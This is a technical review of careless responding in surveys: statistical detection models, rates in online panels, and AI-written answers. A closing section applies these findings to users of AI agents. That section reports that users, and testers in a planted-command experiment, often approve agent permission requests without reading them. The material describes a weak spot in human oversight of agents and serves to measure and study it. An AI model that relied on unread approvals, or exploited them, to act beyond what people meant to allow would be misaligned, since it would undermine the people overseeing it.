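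L(θ, ε) = Π [(1 − ε) f(x_i | θ) + ε g(x_i)],

multiplied over all respondents i. The best estimates of θ and ε are those that make L as large as possible. To find them, software typically starts from a guess, calculates how likely each person is to be careless, re-estimates ε and θ with those probabilities as weights, and repeats until the estimates settle.

The probability that a particular person is careless follows from Bayes' rule:

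P(careless | x_i) = ε g(x_i) / [ε g(x_i) + (1 − ε) f(x_i | θ)].

This is the same calculation as for a flag, but it uses the whole set of answers instead of a pass-or-fail result. If someone's answers are 20 times as likely under the careless distribution as under the attentive one, and 10% of the sample is careless, that person has a 69% chance of being careless.

The result depends heavily on the choice of g. Consider a straightliner who marks 4 ten times on a five-point scale. If careless people choose each answer at random, ten 4s have a probability of (1/5)¹⁰, or about 1 in 9.8 million. If they pick one option at random and repeat it, the probability is 1/5. Suppose some statements are reverse-coded, so attentive people give these answers only one time in a million. With ε at 10%, the random distribution gives the straightliner a 1% chance of being careless, while the straight-line distribution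 gives more than 99.9%.

### Ways of answering carelessly

Researchers commonly use a handful of careless distributions, which leave different traces in the data.

| Type | How the person answers | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Picks every option with equal probability | Contradictory answers to similar questions |
| Straight line | Picks one option and repeats it | A long run that continues through reverse-coded statements |
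| Repeating pattern | Picks a sequence such as 1-2-3-4-5 and repeats it | The order of the answers |
| Midpoint preference | Picks at random, mostly from the middle of the scale | Answers that don't change with the statement, though careful people with mild views look similar |
| Attention lost partway | Answers carefully up to some question, then in one of the other ways | A change in consistency, repetition or speed |

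A single formula can cover several of these types. Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, give the probability that an attentive person i chooses option k or higher on statement j as

P(x_ij ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(α_j θ_i + β_jk)]),

where θ_i is here the person's attitude, α_j is how strongly the statement reflects that attitude (negative if the statement is reverse-coded), and β_jk is how readily people go as high as option k on it. For a careless person, the formula is

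P(x_ij ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(ζ_i + β_k)]).

The right-hand side no longer includes the statement's number j because the statement's content no longer matters. The remaining term, ζ_i, is the person's leaning towards higher or lower options. If this leaning varies enormously between people, each person picks one option for nearly every statement, which is straightlining. If it doesn't vary at all, everyone draws from the same set of probabilities, as in random responding. The formula ignores the order of the answers, so it barely distinguishes someone who repeats 1-2-3-4-5 from someone who clicks at random.

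Uglanova and colleagues tested this model on simulated samples of 500 people. It never detected a careless group in a sample that had none. When 10% of people were careless and answered randomly or favoured certain options, the model estimated their share at as much as 14% if the questionnaire had five similar statements, all worded in the same direction. It underestimated the share of straightliners, with average estimates as low as 6%, and longer scales made this worse. The underestimate was largest when the statements were worded in one direction and strongly reflected the attitude, because attentive people then also tend to choose the same option throughout. Uglanova and colleagues recommend using at least ten statements, worded in both directions and differing in how readily people agree with them.

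Uglanova and colleagues also applied the model to a personality questionnaire that 2,076 American adults had taken, analysing each of its five scales separately. The classifications were fairly stable across scales, with 62% of people classed as attentive on all five and 8% on none. The correlations between these classifications and the number of attention checks passed were only 0.11 to 0.20. Uglanova and colleagues count these correlations as support for the model, but the support is weak. The correlations may be low partly because 91% of respondents passed four or five of the five checks, which left little variation to predict.

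This model puts all careless respondents in one group, and Uglanova and colleagues warn that the group's parameters have no clear interpretation because they average over several kinds of behaviour. A developer who wants to generate careless answers would do better to model each kind separately and estimate how common each one is.

### Latent profile analysis

Latent profile analysis is also a mixture model, but it sorts people by their scores on several detection indices instead of their raw answers. If z_i is the list of person i's scores, the model is

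p(z_i) = Σ π_c N(z_i | μ_c, Σ_c), summed over the classes c,

where π_c is the share of people in class c and N is a normal distribution with that class's averages μ_c and covariances Σ_c. The researcher fits versions with different numbers of classes and keeps the one with the best balance of fit and simplicity. The model doesn't label any class "careless", so the researcher has to decide that from the class averages.

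Meade and Craig (2012) used this method in *Identifying careless responses in survey data* and estimated that 10 to 12% of participants in an online survey belonged to the careless group. According to Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2021) in *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, they also fitted a mixture model to the personality scores themselves. The model divided people into two classes, one whose scores strongly reflected the underlying traits and one whose scores reflected them weakly. Completion time predicted class membership well, which supports interpreting the second class as careless.

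Brühlmann, Petralito and colleagues (2020), in *The quality of data collected online*, followed Meade and Craig's approach with 394 American crowdworkers, who earned $0.60 for a survey of about ten minutes. The analysis sorted respondents into three classes using eight measures, including response time, two attention checks, and whether a written answer met minimum standards.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
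|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sample | 45.9% | 32.7% | 21.3% |
| Passed the bogus item | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Passed the instructed item | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| Adequate written answer | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Even-odd consistency | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| Longest run of identical answers | 9.6 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Minutes taken | 14.6 | 16.9 | 22.0 |

Brühlmann and colleagues concluded that 45.9% of participants showed some form of careless behaviour. That figure probably overestimates how many were careless throughout. Everyone in classes 2 and 3 passed all three pass-or-fail tests, so failing just one put a person in class 1, the supposedly careless class. One test required a written answer of at least 50 words in complete sentences, and someone could fail it and still read every rating-scale question. Class 3 is also hard to interpret, because its members were the slowest and passed every check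 but were less consistent than class 1. They may have been distracted or found the questions difficult.

### Adding response times

Response times can help to distinguish careless answers from attentive ones that look the same. Ulitzsch and colleagues built a model in which a person can be attentive on one screen of a questionnaire and careless on the next. The probability that person i is attentive on screen s is

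P(attentive) = exp(ψ_i − ι_s) / [1 + exp(ψ_i − ι_s)],

where ψ_i is the person's general attentiveness and ι_s is how hard it is to stay attentive on that screen. On an attentive screen, the answers depend on the person's attitudes, and the times depend on the person's speed and on how long each question takes. On a careless screen, every question has the same option probabilities and the same distribution of times. The model requires careless answers to be no slower than attentive ones on average, but individual times can overlap, so no fixed cut-off is necessary.

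Ulitzsch and colleagues applied the model to data from 2,847 German students who answered questions about environmental awareness and enjoyment of science in PISA 2015, an international school assessment. The model classed 6.3% of responses as careless, with 8.0% on the environmental screen and 3.9% on the science screen. When answering carelessly, students chose the four points on the scale with estimated probabilities of 0.14, 0.34, 0.41 and 0.11, so they mostly picked the middle options. A simulator that chose uniformly at random would pick the two end options twice as often.

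Careless answers took about 2.1 seconds at the median, so the usual two-second cut-off would have missed roughly half of them. If the model is right, about two thirds took between 0.9 and 5.1 seconds.

Survey software often records only the total time spent on each screen, which makes the estimates less reliable. In a simulation where 5% of respondents were careless, a simplified model using screen times estimated 9.4%. In the German data, different ways of averaging the times gave estimates from 8.3% to 13.0%. The choice of cut-offs mattered even more. Strict and lenient versions of the multiple-hurdle approach marked 9.9% and 22.8% of the students as careless.

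### Finding where attention stops

A long questionnaire may lose a respondent's attention partway through. The simplest model of this has the person answer questions 1 to c − 1 attentively and the rest carelessly, so that the probability of their answers is

f(x_1, …, x_(c−1) | θ) × g(x_c, …, x_J),

where c is the first careless question and J the last question. Welz and Alfons (2023), in *When Respondents Don't Care Anymore*, estimate c without specifying f or g. Their method, CODERS, calculates two numbers for every answer. The first is the error an autoencoder makes when it reconstructs the answer, which should rise when someone starts answering at random. The second is the length of the repeating sequence to which the answer belongs, where the repeated unit can be a single option or a pattern such as 1-3 or 1-2-3-4-5. For each question, a statistical test compares the averages of both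 numbers before and after it. If the largest difference is big enough, CODERS marks that question as the point where attention stopped.

Welz and Alfons tested CODERS on simulated answers to a 300-question personality survey, with carelessness starting somewhere between questions 30 and 270. It missed 18 to 26% of the careless respondents, depending on how strict the test was. For those it caught, its estimate of where carelessness began was off by two or three questions on average. It found nearly all the straightliners and pattern-repeaters but missed more than half of those who answered at random. It detected very few respondents who chose randomly among the three middle options, and failed to detect those whose attention lapsed and then returned.

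In real answers from about 21,000 people, CODERS found a change in up to 3.8% of respondents, on average around question 145. These figures exclude most straightliners because the survey's author had already removed them. Individual cases show that the simple model is too rigid. One person seems to have answered carelessly until question 63 and attentively after that. Another repeated 5-5-3-3-3 for the first half of the survey and then switched to similar patterns. A better model would let people move back and forth between attentive and careless answering. *Investigating dynamics in attentive and inattentive responding together with their contextual correlates* (Vogelsmeier, Uglanova and colleagues, 2024) does this for studies that send people short questionnaires several times a day. It combines a mixture model with a latent Markov model, in which a person has some probability of switching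 between the two states from one questionnaire to the next.

### Leaving the careless distribution open

All the two-group mixtures above need some assumption about how careless people answer. Kim (2026), in *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding*, avoids this by working with each person's total score on a scale instead of the separate answers. If N_j people have the score z_j, the likelihood is

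L(θ, ε, q) = Π [(1 − ε) p_j(θ) + ε q_j]^(N_j),

where p_j(θ) is the probability that an attentive person gets that score and q_j the probability that a careless person does. The q_j can take any values that add up to 1. Kim assigns prior distributions to ε and the q_j and averages over all their possible values, which leaves a likelihood that depends only on θ. The exact result is a sum over every way of dividing the people with each score into attentive and careless. There are far too many divisions to list, but an algorithm that builds up the sum one score at a time takes about five milliseconds for 500 people.

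The prior favours careless distributions concentrated on a few scores, which suits straightlining, where a respondent gives the same answer to every question. Ten five-point questions, each scored from 0 to 4, have 41 possible totals, but a straightliner can reach only five of them. If four of the questions are reverse-coded, straightliners' totals form spikes at 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24. Random answers produce totals spread smoothly around 20, where many attentive people also score.

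Kim simulated 500 people answering ten questions, with 0 to 40% of them careless in one of six ways: straightlining, repeating patterns, favouring certain options, answering at random, a mixture of types, or switching from attentive to random answers halfway through. For straightlining and repeating patterns, Kim's method estimated the attentive group's average score accurately at every level of carelessness, and its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. For random answering, favouring certain options and the mixture of types, every method Kim compared made errors. Once 20% or more of the people were careless in these ways, the mixture model of Uglanova and colleagues made smaller errors because it used each person's individual answers, which can reveal contradictions.

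A simpler simulation shows that the method can fail badly when attentive and careless people have overlapping scores. Attentive people agreed with each of 20 statements with probability 0.30. When careless people agreed with probability 0.75, the 95% intervals contained the true value of 0.30 in at least 94% of runs, as long as no more than 30% of people were careless. When careless people agreed with probability 0.45, the intervals contained it in 59% of runs with 10% careless and in 10% of runs with 20% careless. A larger sample would not solve this, because it is impossible to tell from the totals alone which scores came from which group.

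Kim also reanalysed the crowdworker data of Brühlmann and colleagues, using the 258 people who passed both attention checks as a reference. On conscientiousness, Kim's method moved the estimated average from 0.668 to 0.701, close to the reference value of 0.710. It changed the estimates little on the other four scales. The mixture model of Uglanova and colleagues came closer to the reference on all five, though only slightly on two. Estimates of ε ranged from 8 to 28% by scale, although about a third of participants had failed at least one check. Kim cautions that ε measures any departure from the attentive model, not the share of careless people.

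### How careless answers create correlations

Careless answers can create a correlation between two unrelated scales when careless and attentive people have different average scores. If the averages are the same, careless answers only add noise, which makes real relationships look weaker. Researchers have long assumed that this weakening is the only effect.

For example, suppose two scales run from 1 to 5 and have no correlation among attentive people, who average 1.5 on both with a variance of 0.36. Another 10% of the sample is careless and averages 3 on both, with a variance of 0.2 and again no correlation. Within each group, a person's score on one scale reveals nothing about the other. In the combined sample, however, someone who scores high on the first scale is more likely to be careless, and so more likely to score high on the second. The covariance is

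ε(1 − ε) × (difference in means)² = 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.5² = 0.2025.

The variance of each scale is the average variance within the groups plus the same term:

0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2025 = 0.5465.

The correlation is therefore 0.2025 / 0.5465, or about 0.37. With 5% careless it would be 0.23, and with 2% it would be 0.11.

The direction of the error depends on attentive people's averages. If they averaged 4.5 on one of the scales instead of 1.5, the false correlation would be −0.37. If they averaged 3 on either scale, there would be no false correlation. If they averaged 3 on both and the scales had a true correlation of 0.5, careless answers would reduce the measured correlation to 0.47, as the traditional view predicts. Carelessness can also reverse a correlation's sign. In the original example, a true correlation of −0.2 would become about +0.08 with 5% careless respondents. *How much carelessness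 is too much?* (Welz, Archimbaud and Alfons, 2024) derives general formulas for this kind of bias.

Psychiatric questionnaires are especially vulnerable to careless answering because most people report few symptoms, so careless people appear to have more. *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures* (Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this in two online samples totalling 779 people, who answered symptom questionnaires and performed a cognitive task. People who were careless on both appeared to have more symptoms and performed differently on the task, which produced false correlations between symptoms and task performance. A larger sample made false positives more likely, because the correlation isn't zero in the combined population of careful and careless people, and more data makes it easier to detect.

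Stosić and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Responding*, argue that the problem affects many published findings in psychology. They reviewed studies with paid online samples in two leading journals and found that most did little or no screening. They also reanalysed data from three prominent articles in which careless respondents had been screened out, and found that many of the effects would have been larger without the screening. Uglanova and colleagues report that correlations rose by about 0.07 when about 14% of respondents were careless. This increase is much smaller than in the worked example, where attentive people's averages are unusually far from the middle of the scale, but it could still make a negligible relationship look real.

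Randomized experiments are less prone to false positives from carelessness because random assignment gives both groups about the same share of careless people. Carelessness then mainly makes real differences look smaller. In an experiment by Brühlmann and colleagues, participants rated the trustworthiness of one of two versions of a website. Removing the careless class increased the difference in ratings between the versions from 0.57 to 0.80 standard deviations.

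Screening can remove a false correlation if it catches enough careless people. Zorowitz and colleagues eliminated theirs by excluding participants flagged by the questionnaires, while excluding people for poor task performance worked less well. But in the worked example, removing half of the careless respondents and none of the attentive ones would lower the correlation only from 0.37 to 0.24.

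## How common careless answering is in online panels

Published rates of careless answering in online surveys run from about 2% to nearly half of the sample. Part of this spread arises because some panels attract more careless people than others. The rest comes from how researchers count careless answering, and two counting rules applied to the same sample can give rates that differ by a factor of more than 40.

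### Gallup's comparison of probability and opt-in panels

In autumn 2025, Gallup surveyed 2,220 American adults from its own probability panel about health, housing, work and civic life. That spring, 7,069 people from seven companies' opt-in panels had answered a nearly identical survey. Raynes compared the two groups on about 20 data-quality flags in *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*. In the probability panel, 57% of people had no flags and the average was 0.7 per person, compared with 38% and 1.9 in the opt-in panels. The gap was widest among adults under 30, who averaged 1.1 flags in the probability panel and 3.5 in the opt-in panels.

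Slides with the same title by Raynes and Marlar (2025) give the full distribution.

| Number of flags | Probability panel | Opt-in panels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 21.4% |
| 2 or 3 | 14.3% | 22.3% |
| 4 to 9 | 3.0% | 15.7% |
| 10 or more | 0% | 2.5% |

Careful people can be flagged too, so 43% is not the share of the probability panel that was careless. If 20 independent checks each wrongly flagged 2% of careful people, a third of an entirely careful sample would be flagged at least once. Three of Gallup's checks, the Mahalanobis distance and the synonym and antonym indices, were also unsuitable for this survey. Raynes and Marlar acknowledge that the questionnaire did not meet the assumptions of these checks, but kept them for comparison. The three produced nearly half of all the flags in the probability panel.

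The averages also exaggerate the difference between the panels. The opt-in survey included attention checks and bogus items, which Gallup left out of the probability survey. The failure rates that Raynes and Marlar list for individual flags add up to 0.73 per person in the probability panel, which matches the published average. For the opt-in panels they add up to only 1.16, while the published average is 1.9, so the rest presumably came from questions that only opt-in respondents saw. If we count only the flags common to both surveys and leave out the three unsuitable ones, the average is about 0.38 flags per person in the probability panel and 0.78 in the opt-in panels. By that count, opt-in respondents had about twice as many flags, rather than the 2.6 times as many that the published averages imply.

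Gallup also tried seven rules that combine flags, such as requiring both speeding and straightlining. They marked between 1.1% and 2.4% of the probability panel, or 24 to 53 people. All seven rules use speeding, which Gallup defined as finishing in less than a third of the median time, and 1.9% of the panel did that. Raynes takes the similar results as a sign that simple rules converge on the same small group, but rules that share a flag would be expected to agree. The median respondent took 6.8 minutes, so someone who clicked through carelessly in four minutes would not count as a speeder. The survey was also short and used well-tested questions. About 2% is therefore better read as a minimum for this kind of panel than as an estimate of how many members answer carelessly.

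### How the removal rule changes the rate

In 2023, Gallup asked six opt-in companies for about 1,000 adults each and did not clean the data. In *Data Quality Issues With Opt-In Panels*, Raynes and Marlar applied four removal rules to the combined sample of 6,178 people, using 20 flags.

| Rule: remove anyone with | Share removed | People removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more flags | 1.02% | 63 |
| 6 or more flags | 9.79% | 605 |
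| 2 or more flags | 43.62% | 2,695 |
| Any of seven chosen flags | 45.89% | 2,835 |

The seven chosen flags were a difficult instructed item, statements true of almost nobody, three questions about the respondent's honesty and attention, speeding, and long runs of identical answers. A paper could report any of the four percentages as "the rate of careless responding". The two-flag rule would have removed about 40% of Gallup's 2025 opt-in sample and 17% of its probability panel.

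To test whether the removals improved accuracy, Raynes and Marlar compared 24 survey results with trusted figures from high-quality surveys, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The removals barely changed the results. The two strictest rules brought them slightly closer to the trusted figures but removed almost half the sample.

This casts doubt on the high rates. When a researcher removes a share f of the sample, an estimate shifts by

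shift = f × (average of those kept − average of those removed).

If removing 43.62% of people moved an estimate by one percentage point, the answers of those removed and those kept would differ by only 2.3 points. Careless people are unlikely to match careful people's average answer by coincidence on most of 24 different questions. It seems more likely that many of the people with two flags were answering properly. The errors that remained probably have more to do with who joins opt-in panels, which removing careless respondents can't correct.

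Jones et al. pooled the rates of careless responding reported in 48 studies of alcohol use that recruited participants online. The combined rate was about 11.7% (95% interval 7.6% to 16.5%). Studies that included more questions designed to detect carelessness tended to report higher rates.

The rate of careless answering also depends heavily on which company supplies the respondents. In the 2023 experiment, Raynes and Marlar found that the same two of the six panels did worst on every measure of carelessness they used, and those panels' results were also furthest from the trusted figures. They concluded that the choice of panel matters more than the choice of flag. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found a similar pattern among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Companies that recruit and manage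 their own members supplied better data than marketplaces that pass on respondents from other firms. Two of the researchers work for Prolific, which runs its own panel and could benefit from this finding, but Gallup's result also suggests that the choice of panel matters.

### Pew's counts of bogus respondents

*Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, a Pew study by Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), analysed more than 60,000 interviews from six sources, collected in spring 2019. It counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, gave several written answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything they were asked about. Bogus respondents made up 7% of the sample from a crowdsourcing platform, 4 to 6% in three opt-in sources, and 1% in each of two panels recruited by post.

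These figures are more than seven years old, and they count bogus respondents, not inattentive ones. Of the bogus respondents, 84% passed an attention check and 87% passed a speed check. Someone who answered without reading the questions would not have counted as bogus if they varied their answers and wrote something relevant. The same project also tested reading directly. Half of the respondents were asked how many hours they spend online each week, and the other half got the same question with an instruction to exclude email. People who read the instruction should report fewer hours. Pew Research Center found a similar drop across the six sources, so opt-in respondents as a group read the wording about as closely as people recruited by post.

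A newer survey gives several rates for one sample. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed the answers of 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024:

- 7% answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon things.
- 12% gave a written answer that was irrelevant, gibberish, generic praise or probably the work of an AI system.
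- 18% claimed at least one of four things that are almost certainly false, such as having visited the International Space Station.
- 48% failed at least one check in a commercial prescreening service.

The last figure is the least informative about attention, because most of the people who failed the prescreening had given a poor written answer or said "yes" too often. Only 12% of those who failed the prescreening, or about 6% of the whole sample, failed a check for inattentiveness.

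Mercer also measured order effects, which give a rough estimate of carelessness without identifying which respondents were careless. On a question about whether undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay legally, 43% chose "should not" when it came first and 34% when it came second. Suppose that a share p of respondents always picks the top option and that order doesn't affect anyone else. If a fraction a of the others choose an option, that option gets p + (1 − p)a of the answers when listed first and (1 − p)a when listed second. The difference is p, or 9% here. The average difference over 13 questions was 7 points. This method can underestimate carelessness, because people who always pick the bottom option cancel out some of those who always pick the top one. It can also overestimate it, because undecided people who read both options may lean towards the first.

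Removing the 18% who failed the trap questions cut the average order effect from 7 points to 3 and the share of habitual yes-sayers from 7% to 1%. Gallup measured something different, so this result is not necessarily better than Gallup's. Habitual yes-saying hardly affects answers to a question that splits the public evenly but can dominate answers to a question about something rare. In a 2022 Pew Research Center experiment, for example, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

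In Pew's 2019 study, 1 to 2% of opt-in respondents said they used one of two invented websites. In its 2024 study, 6% said they used one of the same two. Some of this increase may come from the question format rather than from more careless answering. The 2019 survey asked people to select the sites they used from a list, while the 2024 survey asked for a "yes" or "no" about each site, which gives people who habitually answer "yes" more opportunity to do so.

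### Amazon's Mechanical Turk

Some of the highest rates come from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, where many academics recruited participants cheaply. In August 2018, political scientists judged about 25% of 2,000 MTurk responses untrustworthy. Most of these came from suspicious internet addresses, which were foreign, duplicated or blacklisted. About 6% of respondents claimed two or more rare traits, such as having an artificial limb and belonging to a gang. By July 2020, the share from suspicious addresses had halved to about 10%, but the share claiming two or more rare traits had risen to 21%, and the total judged untrustworthy was 27%.

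These are historical figures for a platform that many researchers have since abandoned. They are also weak evidence about attention, because a suspicious IP address suggests that someone is hiding their location or using several accounts. Just over 2% of the 2018 respondents finished implausibly fast, and their answers were no worse than other people's. Under the broadest definition, about 35% of the 2020 responses were of low quality, compared with about 10% among workers who had completed more than 1,000 tasks.

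### Attempts to reduce carelessness

If carelessness depends mainly on motivation, as Krosnick's theory suggests, encouragement should reduce it. Gallup tested this in a 2023 experiment by asking one random group to promise honest answers and another to promise to pay attention, with a warning that Gallup would check the quality of their answers. A third group made no promise. Neither pledge significantly reduced carelessness on any of the 20 flags or in any of the six panels.

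The survey organisation NORC had more success by contacting people between surveys. Huang, Bilgen and Srivastava (2025), in *Targeting Panelists Who Are Chronically Providing Suboptimal Responses*, searched the histories of NORC's probability panel for people who habitually straightlined, sped through surveys or skipped questions. In a randomized experiment with about 2,000 of them, some received an email explaining why good data matters and how much NORC valued them. The recipients' behaviour improved significantly over the next six months, and they were no more likely to stop taking surveys. The effect was strongest among people who were aged 18 to 34, Black, or without a high-school education, but it faded with time.

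Huang and colleagues found in their experiment that the same people kept answering carelessly across many surveys, but also that careless answering varied strongly with the season in every group. A rate measured in one month may not hold in another, even if the panel's members haven't changed.

### Who is flagged more often

In both of Gallup's studies and in Pew's, young and Hispanic respondents were more likely than others to be flagged. Gallup also found higher rates among people with less education and people answering on phones. In Mercer's data, the flag rate on trap questions was 22 percentage points higher for Hispanic respondents than for non-Hispanic White respondents, and 9 points higher for men than for women.

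Part of this pattern probably comes from false answers to the questions about age and ethnicity. As Kennedy and colleagues point out, surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity with a single yes-or-no question, so about half of the people who answer at random will say "yes". A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose 5% of a sample clicks at random and 10% of the careful respondents are Hispanic. Then the sample appears to be 12% Hispanic:

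0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.12.

Random clickers make up 0.025 / 0.12, or 21%, of the people recorded as Hispanic, but only 0.025 / 0.88, or about 3%, of everyone else. The first rate is about seven times the second, even though ethnicity had nothing to do with who clicked at random. People who say "yes" to everything, or who claim to be Hispanic to qualify for more surveys, would widen the gap.

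Something similar may happen with age. The year-of-birth menu in Mercer's questionnaire started at 2006, so anyone who picked the first year was recorded as 18. It is uncertain whether people do this, because Pew found no sign in 2019 that they were picking the first few states from an alphabetical list.

A probability panel provides a partial check, because its members have little to gain from giving a false identity. In Gallup's probability panel, people under 30 averaged 1.1 flags and people aged 65 and over averaged 0.5. In the opt-in panels, the averages were 3.5 and 0.8. The age difference therefore seems real, but much smaller than in the opt-in panels. Even the smaller difference need not reflect carelessness, since young people may read faster or be more practised with online forms. Raynes and Marlar suggest that cultural differences in how people interpret and answer questions could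 also affect the flags.

Flags also don't reliably show whose answers are accurate. In the 2023 study, Hispanic opt-in respondents overreported smoking by 14.6 points compared with Hispanic people in a probability sample, while the difference for non-Hispanic White respondents was 3.9 points. For health insurance, the difference was larger for non-Hispanic White respondents (7.2 points) than for Hispanic respondents (0.1 points). After Raynes and Marlar adjusted for age, only middle-aged Hispanic respondents had more flags than other people their age. A developer who made young or Hispanic simulated users less attentive based on opt-in data would mostly be reproducing a measurement error.

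### Answers written by AI

Respondents can now ask a chatbot to answer for them, and estimates of how many do so vary even more than estimates of carelessness. In a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), 34% of participants from one platform reported using AI to help with open-ended questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a series of surveys with 250 people in total, found AI-assisted answers in under 10% of responses on Prolific but over 80% on MTurk.

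In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to their 712,930 survey submissions, rather than relying on self-reports or detection software. All of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. The average worker had made about 1,750 submissions, so a single use in three years was enough to be included in the 68%. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Many workers also used other AI services, which the study could not observe, so the true share of assisted submissions may be higher.

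AI that completes surveys without a person appears to be rarer still. In the study that Retraction Watch covered, Gordon and colleagues found almost none outside MTurk. The 11 to 16% of responses they flagged on MTurk looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. A 2026 preprint reported higher rates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. In that preprint, 6% of respondents on Prolific and 40% on MTurk failed tests meant to detect AI, as did 2% of verified humans.

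AI use can make counts of careless respondents too low or too high. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer may not have read the question, but the answer is fluent and relevant, so current checks can miss it and the person is counted as attentive. Conversely, a respondent who looks like a bot may be a person with poor English. The Association for Psychological Science describes research in which suspicious MTurk respondents were shown pictures of objects such as an aubergine, and 96% gave the Indian English name.

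### Choosing a figure

A rate of 2% can serve as a lower bound, since Gallup's combined rules flagged about that share in a probability panel. It can be used to test whether a result would hold up under a small amount of carelessness. It is too low for a longer survey, and it misses most of the careless answering in an opt-in panel.

A reasonable estimate of careless answering in an opt-in panel is 5 to 15%. Justin Sulik, a psychologist, told the Association for Psychological Science that he expects 5 to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform. The pooled rate of 11.7% from Jones et al., the 10 to 12% that Meade and Craig estimated with latent profile analysis, and the 9.79% with six or more flags in Gallup's 2023 sample all fall within this range, as do Mercer's 7% of habitual yes-sayers and 12% of poor written answers. These figures measure different things, so their agreement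 is partly luck. Rates above 40% are useful mainly for budgeting. For example, a researcher who wanted 1,000 people left after removing everyone with two flags would have needed to recruit about 1,800 from Gallup's 2023 panels.

A developer who wants to simulate a user with particular careless habits needs a rate for each habit. Panel rates may not apply to users of agents, but the 2025 slides by Raynes and Marlar give the following shares.

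| Behaviour | Probability panel | Opt-in panels |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually long run of identical answers | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| More than half of the pages answered too fast | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Contradictory answers about household size | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| Much faster in each successive third of the survey | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| Whole survey in under a third of the median time | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Gibberish in a written answer | 0.6% | 1.1% |
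| Most positive option on at least two thirds of rating questions | 0.1% | 0.8% |

These shares can't be added together, because one person may show several of the behaviours. In the probability panel, people who sped through the whole survey had 3.9 other flags on average, which makes speeding one of the better signs of general carelessness. People with an unusually long run of identical answers had 2.2 other flags, and people who answered most pages too fast had only 1.4. Some people in these last two groups were probably careful respondents who had uniform opinions or read quickly, so a developer who used the two shares directly would make straightlining and rushing too common among simulated users.

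## Which survey behaviours carry over to conversations with an AI agent

A survey respondent fills in a fixed form, while an agent's user has a conversation that the agent can steer. Some careless habits look much the same in both settings, but others have different causes. The table pairs six survey behaviours with their nearest counterparts in conversation and gives an invented example of a user's line for each.

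| In a survey | With an agent | What the user might write | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightlining | Approving every confirmation request | "yes", for the ninth time in a row | Well |
| Answering "don't know" | Leaving the decision to the agent | "whatever you think" | Partly, because the answer is often honest |
| Agreeing with any statement | Saying yes to a leading question | "yep, that card's fine", about a card that has expired | Probably, but nobody has a good rate |
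| Skipping items | Answering one of several questions | "blue", when the agent asked for colour, size and address | Probably, but nobody has a good rate |
| Speeding | Replying without reading | "great, when does it arrive?", just after the agent reports that the item has sold out | Well, with new time limits |
| Abandoning the survey | Leaving mid-task | "got to run", or nothing at all | Poorly |

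### Approving everything

Most of the evidence on approval comes from coding agents, many of which ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of these requests, and its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Both articles promote an automated replacement for the requests, so Anthropic has an interest in showing that people barely read them.

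An approval rate doesn't reveal how many requests people approve unread, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Suppose users refuse every bad request that they read and approve everything that they don't read. If d is the share of requests that deserve refusal and u is the share that users leave unread, the refusal rate is

r = (1 − u) × d.

With a refusal rate of 3%, u is zero if 3% of requests deserve refusal, but 70% if 10% do.

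A planted request, like a bogus item in a survey, gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These testers were more like panelists than ordinary users because they were working for pay in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of their own. Some may have read the command and decided it didn't matter. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests fatigue, but people who got through 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start.

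Reports from people who use agents in their own work also suggest that they often approve requests without reading them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Across types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

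Wu and colleagues also found that people who are careful about one thing may be careless about another. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some actions without close review. This was not significantly different from the 67% of other developers who did so. Anthropic reports a similar contrast in Claude Code, where users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many statistical models of careless responding give each person a single level of attentiveness, but a simulated user would need at least two, one for the agent's work and one for its requests.

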